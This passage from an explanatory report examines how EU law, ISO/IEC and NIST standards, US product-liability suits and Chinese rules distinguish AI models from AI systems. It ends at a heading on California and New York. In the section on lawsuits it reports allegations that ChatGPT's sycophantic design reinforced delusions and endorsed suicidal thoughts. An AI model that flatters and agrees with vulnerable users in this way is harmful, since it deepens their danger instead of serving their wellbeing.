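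The Commission has had chances to clear this up but has not. The version it adopted in July 2025 still has the sentences ICCL complained about, and its 2026 draft on high-risk systems refers readers back to that text. According to Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, the first two AI Act cases at the Court of Justice both concern Article 86, on explaining decisions to the people affected, so they may not help either. Lenders have some time, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

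### A file, a chatbot and a spreadsheet

A file of DeepSeek V4-Pro's weights, stored on a disk with no program reading it, is probably not an AI system. It receives no input and generates no output, and in the OECD's terms it holds a component of a system. The Commission does not discuss this case. In paragraph 64 of its guidelines, it notes that the Act also applies to general-purpose AI models, which have their own chapter, but it leaves the difference between those models and AI systems out of scope. The file can therefore fall outside Article 3(1) and still contain something the Act regulates.

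A chatbot built on the same weights is clearly an AI system. It runs on machines and writes its replies without a person dictating them. Its objectives are partly implicit in its training. It infers in both senses, since training derived the model from data and the model now turns each question into an answer. Those answers are content that can influence what users do. The chatbot qualifies even though its weights stay fixed between updates. The minimum software needed to turn the file into a "system" is less clear, but serving software and a text box would seem to be enough.

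A spreadsheet formula that multiplies a price by 0.2 to work out the tax is not an AI system. It arguably passes the test of autonomy because it produces its output without help, but a person wrote the whole rule and nothing was inferred. The Commission expressly excludes standard spreadsheet software without AI features. A lender's scorecard in a spreadsheet is harder to classify. Its formula might take off 3 points for a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000, and 13 for a single payment that was a month late. An auditor could not tell from the formula whether a person or an algorithm had chosen those income bands. On one reading of the guidelines, the lender has an AI system only if an algorithm chose them.

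## How do ISO/IEC and NIST separate a model from a system?

The OECD and the EU focused mostly on defining an AI system and left the model inside it rather vague. Technical standards define the model more precisely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, through a joint committee of experts sent by national standards bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes its own guidance. The standards and the guidance are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

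### Four definitions from 2022

The basic vocabulary is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), also known by its number, 22989.

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 |
|---|---|
| AI system | An "engineered system" that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| AI component | A "functional element that constructs an AI system" |
| Model | A "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data" |
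| Machine learning model | A "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction based on input data or information" |

With a chatbot, the AI system is the whole working service, and the language model is one of its components. The search software and the text box are presumably others. The language model also counts as a machine learning model, because it turns input into predictions. Sun and colleagues quote a later clause under which an AI system contains a model, uses it to produce predictions, and bases recommendations, decisions and actions on those predictions.

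The general definition of a model is much wider. ISO/IEC took it from a 2006 standard and added "or data". Read literally, it covers a wooden model ship in a test tank. It suits an older kind of AI program, which used a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and a separate component to choose between them. Sun and colleagues point out that today's language models fit the definition poorly. A network fresh from pre-training roughly represents its training text. Fine-tuning makes that representation less accurate, for example by making offensive language rarer than it was in the data, but people still consider the result a model. The definition of a machine learning model avoids this problem because it depends on what the construct does.

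The 2022 ISO/IEC standard uses the phrase "AI model" without defining it, which has confused even specialists. Sun and colleagues found a 2024 paper that presented the definition of a machine learning model as the definition of an AI model. A newer ISO/IEC document on testing, TS 42119-2 (2025), defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". This definition includes the hand-written rules of an expert system but excludes physical models such as the wooden ship.

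These definitions leave it unclear where a model ends and the rest of the system begins. A safety filter trained on examples of harmful text is also a machine learning model, so a chatbot with such a filter contains at least two models. The 2022 standard also describes a prediction as the primary output of an AI system, although a machine learning model generates predictions too. Someone who reports "prediction accuracy" in ISO/IEC's terms could therefore mean the accuracy of the model or of the whole system.

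### The generative-AI amendment

ISO/IEC has drafted an amendment on generative AI but has not published it, so the wording could still change. National bodies voted on the draft between August 25 and November 17, 2025. The European catalogue entry for the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), gives March 17, 2027 as the publication date.

The draft defines an AI model as a model "used in an AI system". A file of weights that nobody has built into a system is therefore a model but not yet an AI model, which makes the definition awkward for assessing weights before release. A foundation model is an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. A large language model is a machine learning model that encodes the workings of natural language in a large number of parameters.

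The draft's more useful additions concern the parts of a system outside the weights. It treats software that combines retrieval with text generation as a kind of generative AI system, and notes that adding documents this way requires no retraining. A prompt is an input to the system, and may be fixed or editable. So a company that rewrites its system prompt or replaces its document database changes the system but not the model. Sun and colleagues reach the same result by asking whether a component consists of trained parameters. Their test also counts some add-ons as part of the model, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights attached to a network whose own weights stay frozen.

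### Standards about organisations

Three other ISO/IEC standards are about managing AI, and only one of them is about a particular system.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes the standard's method as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, with a list of controls in an annex. An organisation can be certified as conforming to the standard. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has procedures for AI risk, but certification does not require anyone to measure how often any one of its products goes wrong.

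ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It also describes a process, but one that the organisation applies to particular systems and projects. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, given its intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Each assessment covers one system in its context, so two hospitals that use the same software on different patients may need different assessments.

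### NIST's framework and its companions

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can generate outputs "influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of objectives. NIST credits the OECD's 2019 recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989 as sources. "Engineered" comes from ISO/IEC, while "machine-based", the reference to environments and a sentence about "varying levels of autonomy" come from the OECD. NIST dropped "human-defined" from the objectives ten months before the OECD did. It also left "content" out of its examples of outputs, although ISO/IEC had included it the year before, but chatbots still qualify because the outputs listed are only examples.

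The framework is built around four functions that an organisation carries out: govern, map, measure and manage. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* objects that this makes the unit of analysis the organisation's risk-management process rather than the measured behaviour of a model, and finds the same gap in the management-system standards. Eticas audits AI systems and has its own taxonomy to promote, but the objection seems right. The "measure" function calls for testing, but the organisation has to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

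NIST has since added three documents with narrower subjects:

- AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, is a companion to the framework. NIST finalised it on July 26, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It applies the four functions to risks such as confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content. NIST recognises in it that risks may arise in a model or system, in a particular application, or across the wider ecosystem, so no single unit is its object.
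- AI 800-1 is about developers of foundation models and the risk that people will deliberately misuse those models. The latest version appears to be the second public draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). "Dual-use" means that the same abilities can serve harmless and harmful ends.
- AI 800-2 is about automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST took comments on the initial draft until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and does not seem to have issued a final version.

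The title of AI 800-2 refers to language models, but a test may involve more than the weights. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers of its evaluation guidance to AI 800-2 and other documents for the design of scaffolds and sandboxes in agent tests. Adversarial testing of safeguards is outside the scope of the NAAIMES guidance.

### A triage chatbot under each document

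Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model and builds a chatbot that advises patients whether to come to the emergency department, see a doctor within days, or stay at home. The hospital writes the system prompt, adds a filter, and connects the model to software that looks up the hospital's triage protocols. The last column of the table shows what could go unassessed if the people concerned followed only the document in that row.

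| Document | Its object here | What could go unassessed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The hospital's policies and procedures for AI | How often the chatbot sends a heart attack home |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The hospital's process for finding and treating AI risks | Any risk nobody thought to put on the list |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The chatbot and its effects on patients and others | What else the bought model can do, for other customers |
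| NIST framework with AI 600-1 | The hospital's management of the chatbot, including its generative AI risks | Whether the error rate is acceptable, unless the hospital sets a limit |
| NIST AI 800-1 | The developer's foundation model and its deliberate misuse | Bad advice to an honest patient |
| NIST AI 800-2 | The language model in a benchmark test | The hospital's prompt, protocols and patients |

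Some made-up numbers show how much a benchmark could miss. Testers give the model the correct protocol for each of a set of urgent cases, and it recommends the right action in 98% of them. In the finished chatbot, the search software finds the correct protocol only 90% of the time. When it finds the wrong one, the advice is right in half of cases. The chatbot's success rate is then

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932.

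If 200 urgent patients use the chatbot in a month, about 14 get the wrong advice, compared with the 4 expected from the benchmark. The testers were measuring only the model, so they made no error. Assessors examining the whole chatbot under ISO/IEC 42005 should find the problem if they test the search software on realistic questions. An auditor checking the hospital against ISO/IEC 42001 would more likely ask whether it had a procedure for such tests.

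Using several documents together can still leave gaps. For example, patients may describe chest pain in slang that the model handles badly. The developer could reasonably leave this to the hospital deploying the model, while the hospital assumes that a leading model understands ordinary speech. Both could follow their own guidance without either testing how the model handles slang. To avoid this, they would have to agree in advance who tests what, probably in the contract.

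### Conflicts with the AI Act

Unlike the AI Act's definition, ISO/IEC's does not require inference, so it could include the spreadsheet that calculates a tax. Somebody engineered the spreadsheet, it generates an output, and a person chose the objective. A note adds that an AI system "can use" AI techniques to develop a model, which makes those techniques sound optional. ISO/IEC presumably didn't intend to include the spreadsheet, but its wording doesn't exclude it, and NIST's doesn't clearly exclude it either.

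Elsewhere ISO/IEC's definition is the narrower one. The Act covers systems with implicit objectives, while ISO/IEC still requires human-defined ones.

The European Commission and ISO/IEC also define autonomy differently. The Commission requires only some independence from people, while ISO/IEC requires that a system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention or oversight. The triage chatbot is autonomous enough for the Act, but ISO/IEC would call it automated. A hospital that described it as "not autonomous" in its documents could be correct under the standard but mislead a regulator.

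The most consequential difference is in the definition of risk. ISO's general guidance, which 23894 builds on, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A wrong triage decision that harms a patient and never leads to a complaint is a risk in the Act's sense, but it belongs in the hospital's ISO-style risk register only if patient safety is among the hospital's objectives. It should be, but a company selling the chatbot may have other priorities.

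European standards were supposed to help with this. In May 2023, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for "harmonised" standards. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Following a harmonised standard is optional, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the Act, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains. The deadline has passed, and the full set was still unpublished in October 2026, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

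JTC 21 has been drafting its own standards on quality management (prEN 18286) and risk management (prEN 18228), although *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) expected the EU to harmonise published standards including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that prEN 18286 requires a provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to each of its AI systems. This makes the individual system more important than it is in ISO/IEC 42001. prEN 18228 covers continuous risk management over a system's life cycle, which for an agent includes deciding when its actions need a person's involvement.

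These drafts fit the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage, better than they separate a model from a system. The Act sets a different risk-management process for general-purpose models, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* predicts that the harmonised standards will focus on procedures for showing conformity and cover little risk vocabulary. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023, including its reference to human-defined objectives, but this did not change the Act's definitions. The drafters also cannot copy a definition of "AI model" from the Act because it does not contain one, as the European Data Protection Supervisor noted in 2025.

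## When does the EU AI Act regulate the model and when the system?

The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, general-purpose AI models. The obligations for a system depend mainly on what it is for, while those for a model depend on how general and capable it is. Both sets of rules can apply to a single chatbot, and a safeguard that counts towards compliance with one set may not count towards compliance with the other.

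### Use for systems, capability for models

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. It bans some practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for non-medical, non-safety reasons. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs and scoring exams among the high-risk uses. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed as such. Other systems have no obligations, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put their share at 85%. A developer could use the same model weights to build a system at each level, such as a monitor that infers call-centre workers' emotions from their voices, a CV sorter, a companion chatbot and a spam filter.

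The model rules apply to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(63), such a model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

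Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. Recital 100 adds that this versatility has to come from integrating the model. An ordinary chat app qualifies, but a tool that uses the same model only to read invoices probably doesn't, even though the model is still general-purpose.

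Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This supports treating a chatbot as a system, but not a file of weights on a disk. The Commission applies the same reasoning to agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and are normally systems because they have some form of interface.

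The interface example needs qualifying, because the same recital lists application programming interfaces (APIs) among the ways to supply a model. A company that sells API access therefore seems to be supplying a model, and a customer who adds a chat window creates the system. But some APIs now include web search and other tools, and it is unclear from the recital how many of these turn the service into a system.

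### The test for a general-purpose model

"Significant generality" is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), numbered C(2025) 5045, offer a rough test. Like the guidelines on AI systems, they are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It treats a model as general-purpose if

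- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or can turn text into images or video.

The European Commission chose 10²³ because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Such a model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may switch to other criteria later.

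The test has exceptions in both directions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only transcribes speech. It passes the test because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the test because it generates neither language nor images, and it is also too narrow to be general-purpose. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, though the Commission gives no example of one.

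In one example, the Commission misapplies the criterion. It finds that a model that sharpens images qualifies because it "can generate images", but the criterion requires text-to-image generation. The error doesn't change the outcome, because the deciding question is whether the model is general enough, and this one is too narrow. The compute figure is only a shortcut for judging generality.

### The systemic-risk class

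Some general-purpose models face stricter rules because they are classified as models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies mainly by having high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's answers on agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that assessment.

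Providers in this class have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Providers of free and open-source models in this class also lose their exemption from the documentation duties.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But the Commission also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the pre-training figure, would bring V4-Pro to the threshold. The Commission also allows estimates a 30% margin of error, so a provider could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was as high as 12.6 × 10²⁴.

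In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, and the compute used to train the parent model does not count toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A distilled model could therefore have much of a leading model's ability and stay below the threshold, in which case the Commission would have to rely on designation or on tests of the model's capabilities.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. In the notification, it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of evidence is on the provider, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so a model that would have counted as high-impact in 2025 might not if its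 provider notified the Commission today.

### Why safeguards do not remove the label

Paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines covers providers who accept that their model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class. Mitigations can only help the provider meet the obligations that come with that classification.

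So the legal classification applies to the model before its safeguards are taken into account. The hypothetical model succeeded in 40% of harmful attempts on its own and 2% behind the product's safeguards. If it has high-impact capabilities, its legal status is the same in both settings.

There are good practical reasons to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The obligations for that class include checking that mitigations are effective. If a good filter took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty under these rules to keep testing the filter, and could then weaken it. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the filter. And when a provider notifies the Commission during training, many of the safeguards are still only planned, so the Commission would have to rely on the provider's promises about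 them.

The wording of the Act gives less support to the Commission's exclusion of mitigations. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, despite meeting the threshold, exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, and safeguards and restricted access can change both. In paragraph 33 of its guidelines, the Commission also accepts that some models with high-impact capabilities may present no systemic risk. But with mitigations excluded, it is hard to think of many arguments the provider of such a model could still use, and the Commission doesn't suggest any.

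The line between a capability and a mitigation is also unclear. Suppose a developer removes dangerous virology papers from the training data, so the model never learns the subject. In paragraph 35, the Commission invites providers to describe their data curation and training techniques as evidence about capabilities. But removing the papers is also a safety measure, and in paragraph 23 the Commission treats all of the provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, which would include training it to refuse. If the model matches the best models in everything except virology, it probably still has high-impact capabilities overall, and paragraph 40 may then prevent the developer from relying on the gap. That seems harsh, because the gap is in the weights and an operator cannot simply switch it off.

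The Commission also asks providers about "expected tool use". Tools and filters are both outside the weights, but tools can count towards a model's capabilities while filters cannot lower its assessed risk. This is inconsistent if the aim is to describe the weights alone. It makes more sense as a worst-case assessment, since an attacker would try to add tools and remove filters.

Paragraph 40 is probably the right policy, though its reading of Article 52(2) is open to challenge. The burden it imposes is moderate, because classification brings obligations and not a ban. The Commission also wants the measures to be proportionate to the risk, so good safeguards still matter after classification.

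On the system track, safeguards can decide whether a system is legal. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as systems in which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, gives data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as examples of such measures. Two image generators could therefore share the same weights, and only the one without adequate safeguards would be illegal. The ban is not meant to stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability.

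### A company's own model in its own chatbot

When a company puts its own general-purpose model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market along with the system, even if no outsider can obtain the model separately. The definition of a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into a system, expressly includes a company that uses its own model.

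| | The model | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What decides its class | Generality and capability, with compute as a proxy | Intended use |
| Basic duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, marking generated content |
| What adds duties | High-impact capabilities or designation | A high-risk use, such as sorting CVs |
| Who has the duties if another company builds the chatbot | The model's provider | The chatbot's provider |

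Suppose the company trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and launches the chatbot as a general assistant. The model is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class from the start. If the company later sells a version for ranking job applicants, that version is a high-risk system, and the high-risk requirements will apply to it from December 2, 2027. The model's class stays the same because its capabilities have not changed. The systemic-risk duties remain even if the company withdraws the recruitment version.

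The duties also require different evidence. Tests of whether the model could help with a cyberattack would be relevant to its systemic risk, but would reveal little about whether the recruitment tool ranks women fairly. Assessing that requires testing the finished tool on realistic job applications.

### Who supervises the system

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act also assigned it to monitor AI systems built by the same provider as their model. The Digital Omnibus gave it exclusive authority over those systems and over systems whose model comes from another company in the same "undertaking", or corporate group. The Office is now also responsible for AI systems that are part of, or qualify as, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the model. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital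 Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

Where a system and its model come from the same company or group, there are four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
- AI in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
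- AI for the administration of justice.

The exceptions exist mainly because specialist national authorities already supervise these areas. They do not apply to large platforms. The European Data Protection Supervisor continues to supervise systems used by the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office can supervise deployers, the organisations that use a system, only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same group as the provider. If a school uses an exam-scoring tool made by a model developer, the Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the school.

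As a result, two systems with the same weights and the same use can have different supervisors. For example, a model developer and a small firm might sell rival CV sorters built on the developer's model. Both tools must meet the same high-risk requirements. If a fault in the weights makes both rank women lower, the AI Office can investigate the developer's tool and the model together. The national authority supervising the small firm can examine the firm's tool, but would have to ask the AI Office to obtain the model's technical documentation. Supervision by the AI Office therefore helps most where one company controls both the model and the system.

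The Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and arrange the outside assessments that some high-risk systems need before launch. Procedural rules are still pending. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission consulted until November 9 on draft rules for access to evidence and time limits for fines. Rijo describes both categories of system as new in 2026, but the 2025 guidelines already mention the monitoring of systems built by the model's own provider.

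### Are the 2025 guidelines still current?

The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines on general-purpose models since July 2025. Its own page for them is dated July 18, 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the same date in a list that runs to July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes because it describes the same 10²³ threshold. The Omnibus also left the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51 unchanged.

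Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. Paragraph 101 already needs an update because it describes the AI Office's role as it was before the Omnibus.

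## Which laws regulate the product, the service or the company instead?

The EU's AI Act builds on safety laws for lifts, toys and medical devices that long predate the use of AI in those products. Elsewhere, the law may apply to a product that has injured someone, a service open to the public, or the company that trained the model.

### AI inside a regulated product

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A program that reads scans for tumours may itself be a medical device, while a program that stops lift doors from closing on people is a component of the lift. In both cases the assessor examines the finished product, and the general abilities of any model inside matter only if they affect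 the product.

A part counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The original Act didn't explain "safety function", and the European Parliament and Council worried that the high-risk class would grow too wide. Since the 2026 Omnibus, a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control. DLA Piper contrasts software that optimises a factory's energy use, which may only waste energy if it fails, with software that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

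The change has less effect than it seems to, because the failure test still applies. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, even if the provider sells it as a convenience. A program that decides which lift goes to which floor is outside the definition if a malfunction would only keep people waiting. If it also controls the lift's speed, it is probably a safety component.

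The Omnibus also disregards outside assessments that a product needs only for other reasons, such as radio interference. These provisions apply from August 2, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and that the Commission must instead write the substantive requirements into the EU's machinery rules. The same vision program will therefore come under different laws in a factory robot and in a lift.

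### More units of the same "type and model"

Product lawyers use "model" to mean a design that a manufacturer sells many units of, such as a model of car. The Omnibus uses the word in this sense in its transition rule, rather than to mean a trained network.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. This left unclear whether the exemption also covers units built afterwards to the same design. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council say it does, as long as at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully sold before then and the design stays the same.

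Suppose a manufacturer sells one lift with an AI door sensor in July 2028 and 5,000 identical lifts over the next five years. The duties for lifts start on August 2, 2028, so all 5,001 escape them. A competitor that sells its first lift in September has to comply from the start. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

The phrase "type and model" appears in the recital but not in Article 111(2) itself. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, so the manufacturer will probably be safe, but it is relying on an explanation of the rule rather than the rule itself. The rule could also discourage improvements, because if a better sensor counts as a significant change, a manufacturer that installs one would lose its exemption. The rule also fits hosted software badly. A CV sorter on the provider's servers has no individual units, so it is unclear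 whether a new customer's account is another unit or just another user of the same one.

### Software as a defective product in the EU

Product safety law mostly applies before a sale, while product liability law decides who pays after an injury. The EU's revised liability rules apply to products marketed after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

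The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, so a hosted chatbot is a product even though its users never receive a copy. The provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A file of weights is harder to classify because it is neither source code nor a running program. It can probably be a component, which the directive defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into or connected with a product.

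Someone injured by an app could claim against the developer of the model inside it as well as the app's maker, if the model made the app defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the defect. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the result. It is debatable whether this exemption would protect DeepSeek, which publishes V4-Pro's weights for free but also sells access to the same model.

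A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, including by children. A list of warnings cannot make a dangerous product safe. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software still under their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. The manufacturer of a hosted chatbot controls the software for as long as it runs the service, so it remains liable for defects introduced by later changes.

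The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court will presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person win compensation. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant would have to challenge a biased CV sorter under other laws.

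### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and product liability comes mostly from state law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters in the Character.AI app. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service.

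On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in the Character.AI case proceed. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. One court had rejected a product claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, because the harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case alleging that its design distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

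That line is hard to apply to a language model. One alleged design defect was that the characters had human mannerisms, which reach the user only through the words the model produces. Training shapes both the manner and the content of those words, and it is difficult to remove one without the other.

Conway also accepted, for the time being, that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app. It would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. The law could therefore also treat the model as a component of the defective product.

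On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective, that it caused the death, or that Google was responsible. She was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech, but she did not hold that it wasn't. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before any court reached the merits. It also says the product question remained open, which understates the order, although one trial judge's ruling at this stage does not bind other courts.

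### The cases since

OpenAI has become the main defendant. On February 3, 2026, a California Superior Court judge grouped lawsuits against the company, twelve according to The National Law Review, so that one court could manage them together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design", meaning a tendency to flatter and agree. The cases will test Conway's distinction, because sycophancy is a trained tendency that appears in what the chatbot writes.

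Coordination determines where the cases are heard but doesn't decide who is right. Another ruling is also easy to read too much into. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue, rejecting an argument based on the family's parallel case in state court.

OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit against Google over Gemini on school-issued laptops, in which the plaintiffs object to a particular rollout to children. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys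 general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five new private complaints from the same week.

Legislators could settle by statute whether chatbots are products. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would define them as products and make their providers strictly liable. Until a statute or an appeal court settles the question, plaintiffs have good reason to attribute the harm to a flaw in the app's design, and defendants have good reason to attribute it to the chatbot's words.

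### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The term "provider" includes companies that offer the service through a programming interface. Providers are responsible for the content as its producers. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

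Some of these duties extend to the model. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, and a technical document from 2024 required those building on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed. The document also required assessors to test the output with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a question bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. But the duties apply because the provider offers a service to the public, so a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public is outside the Measures, however capable its model.

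The Measures therefore cover DeepSeek's chat app and a public service that uses V4-Pro through its API. They do not cover the agent for DeepSeek's own staff or a service sold only abroad. The downloadable weights are less clear, but the Measures probably apply only when someone uses them to serve the public in China. Other Chinese laws may apply where the Measures do not, but the Measures would not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps to itself. They suit a government whose main concern is what the public reads, and are a poor fit for risks that arise before launch.

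### Frontier models in California and New York

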